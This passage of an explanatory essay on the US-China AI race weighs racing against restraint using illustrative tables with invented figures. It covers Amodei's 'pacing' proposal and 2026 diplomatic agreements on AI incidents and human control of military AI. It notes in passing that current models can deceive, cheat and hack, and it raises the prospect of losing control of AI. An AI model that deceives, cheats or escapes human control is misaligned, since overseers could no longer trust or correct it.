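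The figures should also differ between scenarios. The next table keeps the chance of being first at 80% with racing and 40% with restraint, and the other inputs are again invented. For the military scenario, the risk also includes a major war.

| Scenario | Risk if racing | Risk if restrained | Value of rival's win (v) | Score for racing | Score for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, alignment very hard | 80% | 60% | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
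| Fast takeoff, alignment fairly easy | 5% | 3% | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Slow takeoff, several countries | 5% | 2% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Narrow military advantage | 3% | 1% | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

When alignment is very hard, restraint is better for any v above 0, so racing makes sense only for a country that would rather have everyone lose control than have its rival win. When alignment is fairly easy, racing is better unless v is above about 0.95. In the slow and military scenarios, the scores are so close that a small change in the inputs would reverse their order.

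A government has to choose before it knows which scenario it is in. Suppose it is sure of a fast takeoff but doesn't know how hard alignment is. If v is 0.5, it should race unless it puts the chance that alignment is very hard above 64%. If v is 0.9, a 10% chance is enough to favor restraint.

Racing might also lower the value of a country's own victory. If secrecy and haste damaged its democracy enough to cut that value from 1 to 0.8, the value of a rival's victory at which racing and holding back tie would fall from the original 0.74 to 0.40. A country that still valued its rival's victory at 0.5 would then do better to hold back.

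### Slowing down without stopping

In September 2026 Amodei proposed a middle course that he calls pacing. Companies would keep training models but take long enough over each one to align it, build safeguards and let outside evaluators check the work. The plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order. First, each leading company gives evaluators the same access as its employees. Then companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments try to reach whatever verifiable agreement they can with authoritarian ones.

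Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic has committed itself to the first step, which reduces its lead only a little. The second is harder. Amodei says that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. Such coordination might also use up the American lead. Suppose American companies are six months ahead of Chinese ones and halve their speed while the Chinese companies continue as before. After a year the two sides would be level, and the Americans would have delayed their own progress by only six months. To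 delay it by a full year, they would have to go at half speed for two years and would end up six months behind. The Americans might lose less ground than this, because Chinese companies learn partly from American models and would have less to copy.

Pacing at home would still reduce one source of danger, the pressure American companies put on one another. A common speed limit would let each take more care without losing ground to the others. Karpf agrees that a commercial race to the bottom makes the risks worse, but he doesn't trust the industry to run its own slowdown. He points out that Anthropic is currently winning the commercial race and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could help whichever company was ahead when it started. That risk is a good reason to have governments set the limits, but it doesn't show that limits are a mistake.

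Amodei published a second essay on the subject in November, proposing principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026) lists five in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit is the most relevant to a race between countries, because full recursive self-improvement could make a short lead decisive. The limit would also be hard to enforce abroad, since the work would happen inside a company's own computers.

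### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments took a first step in September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited the White House. They agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese State Council called them an "AI Dialogue". Both governments promised an exchange by the end of November.

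Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to reveal. These details matter because either government might hesitate to admit an accident or reveal what its best system could do.

On 10 November Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Sharing these methods is one of the easiest ways to make a race safer, because it lets each country take better precautions without falling behind. The main drawback is that tests can reveal a model's capabilities.

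Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than a 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the new pledge will work. Human involvement could mean approving an AI's list of targets in a few seconds, which would give the person little control.

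The pledge and the incident channel could make an accidental war less likely, but they don't limit how fast either country develops AI. In Abraham and colleagues' terms, they leave the advantage of being first unchanged. Those researchers think cooperation needs both a shared understanding of the dangers and a way for each country to verify what the other is doing. Repeated talks might convince both governments that they see the same dangers, but the governments have announced nothing on verification.

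The two countries continued to compete throughout the talks. The new American chip restrictions came the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the restrictions, along with an unfinished tariff deal, as a test of the improved relationship. Bessent said that the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
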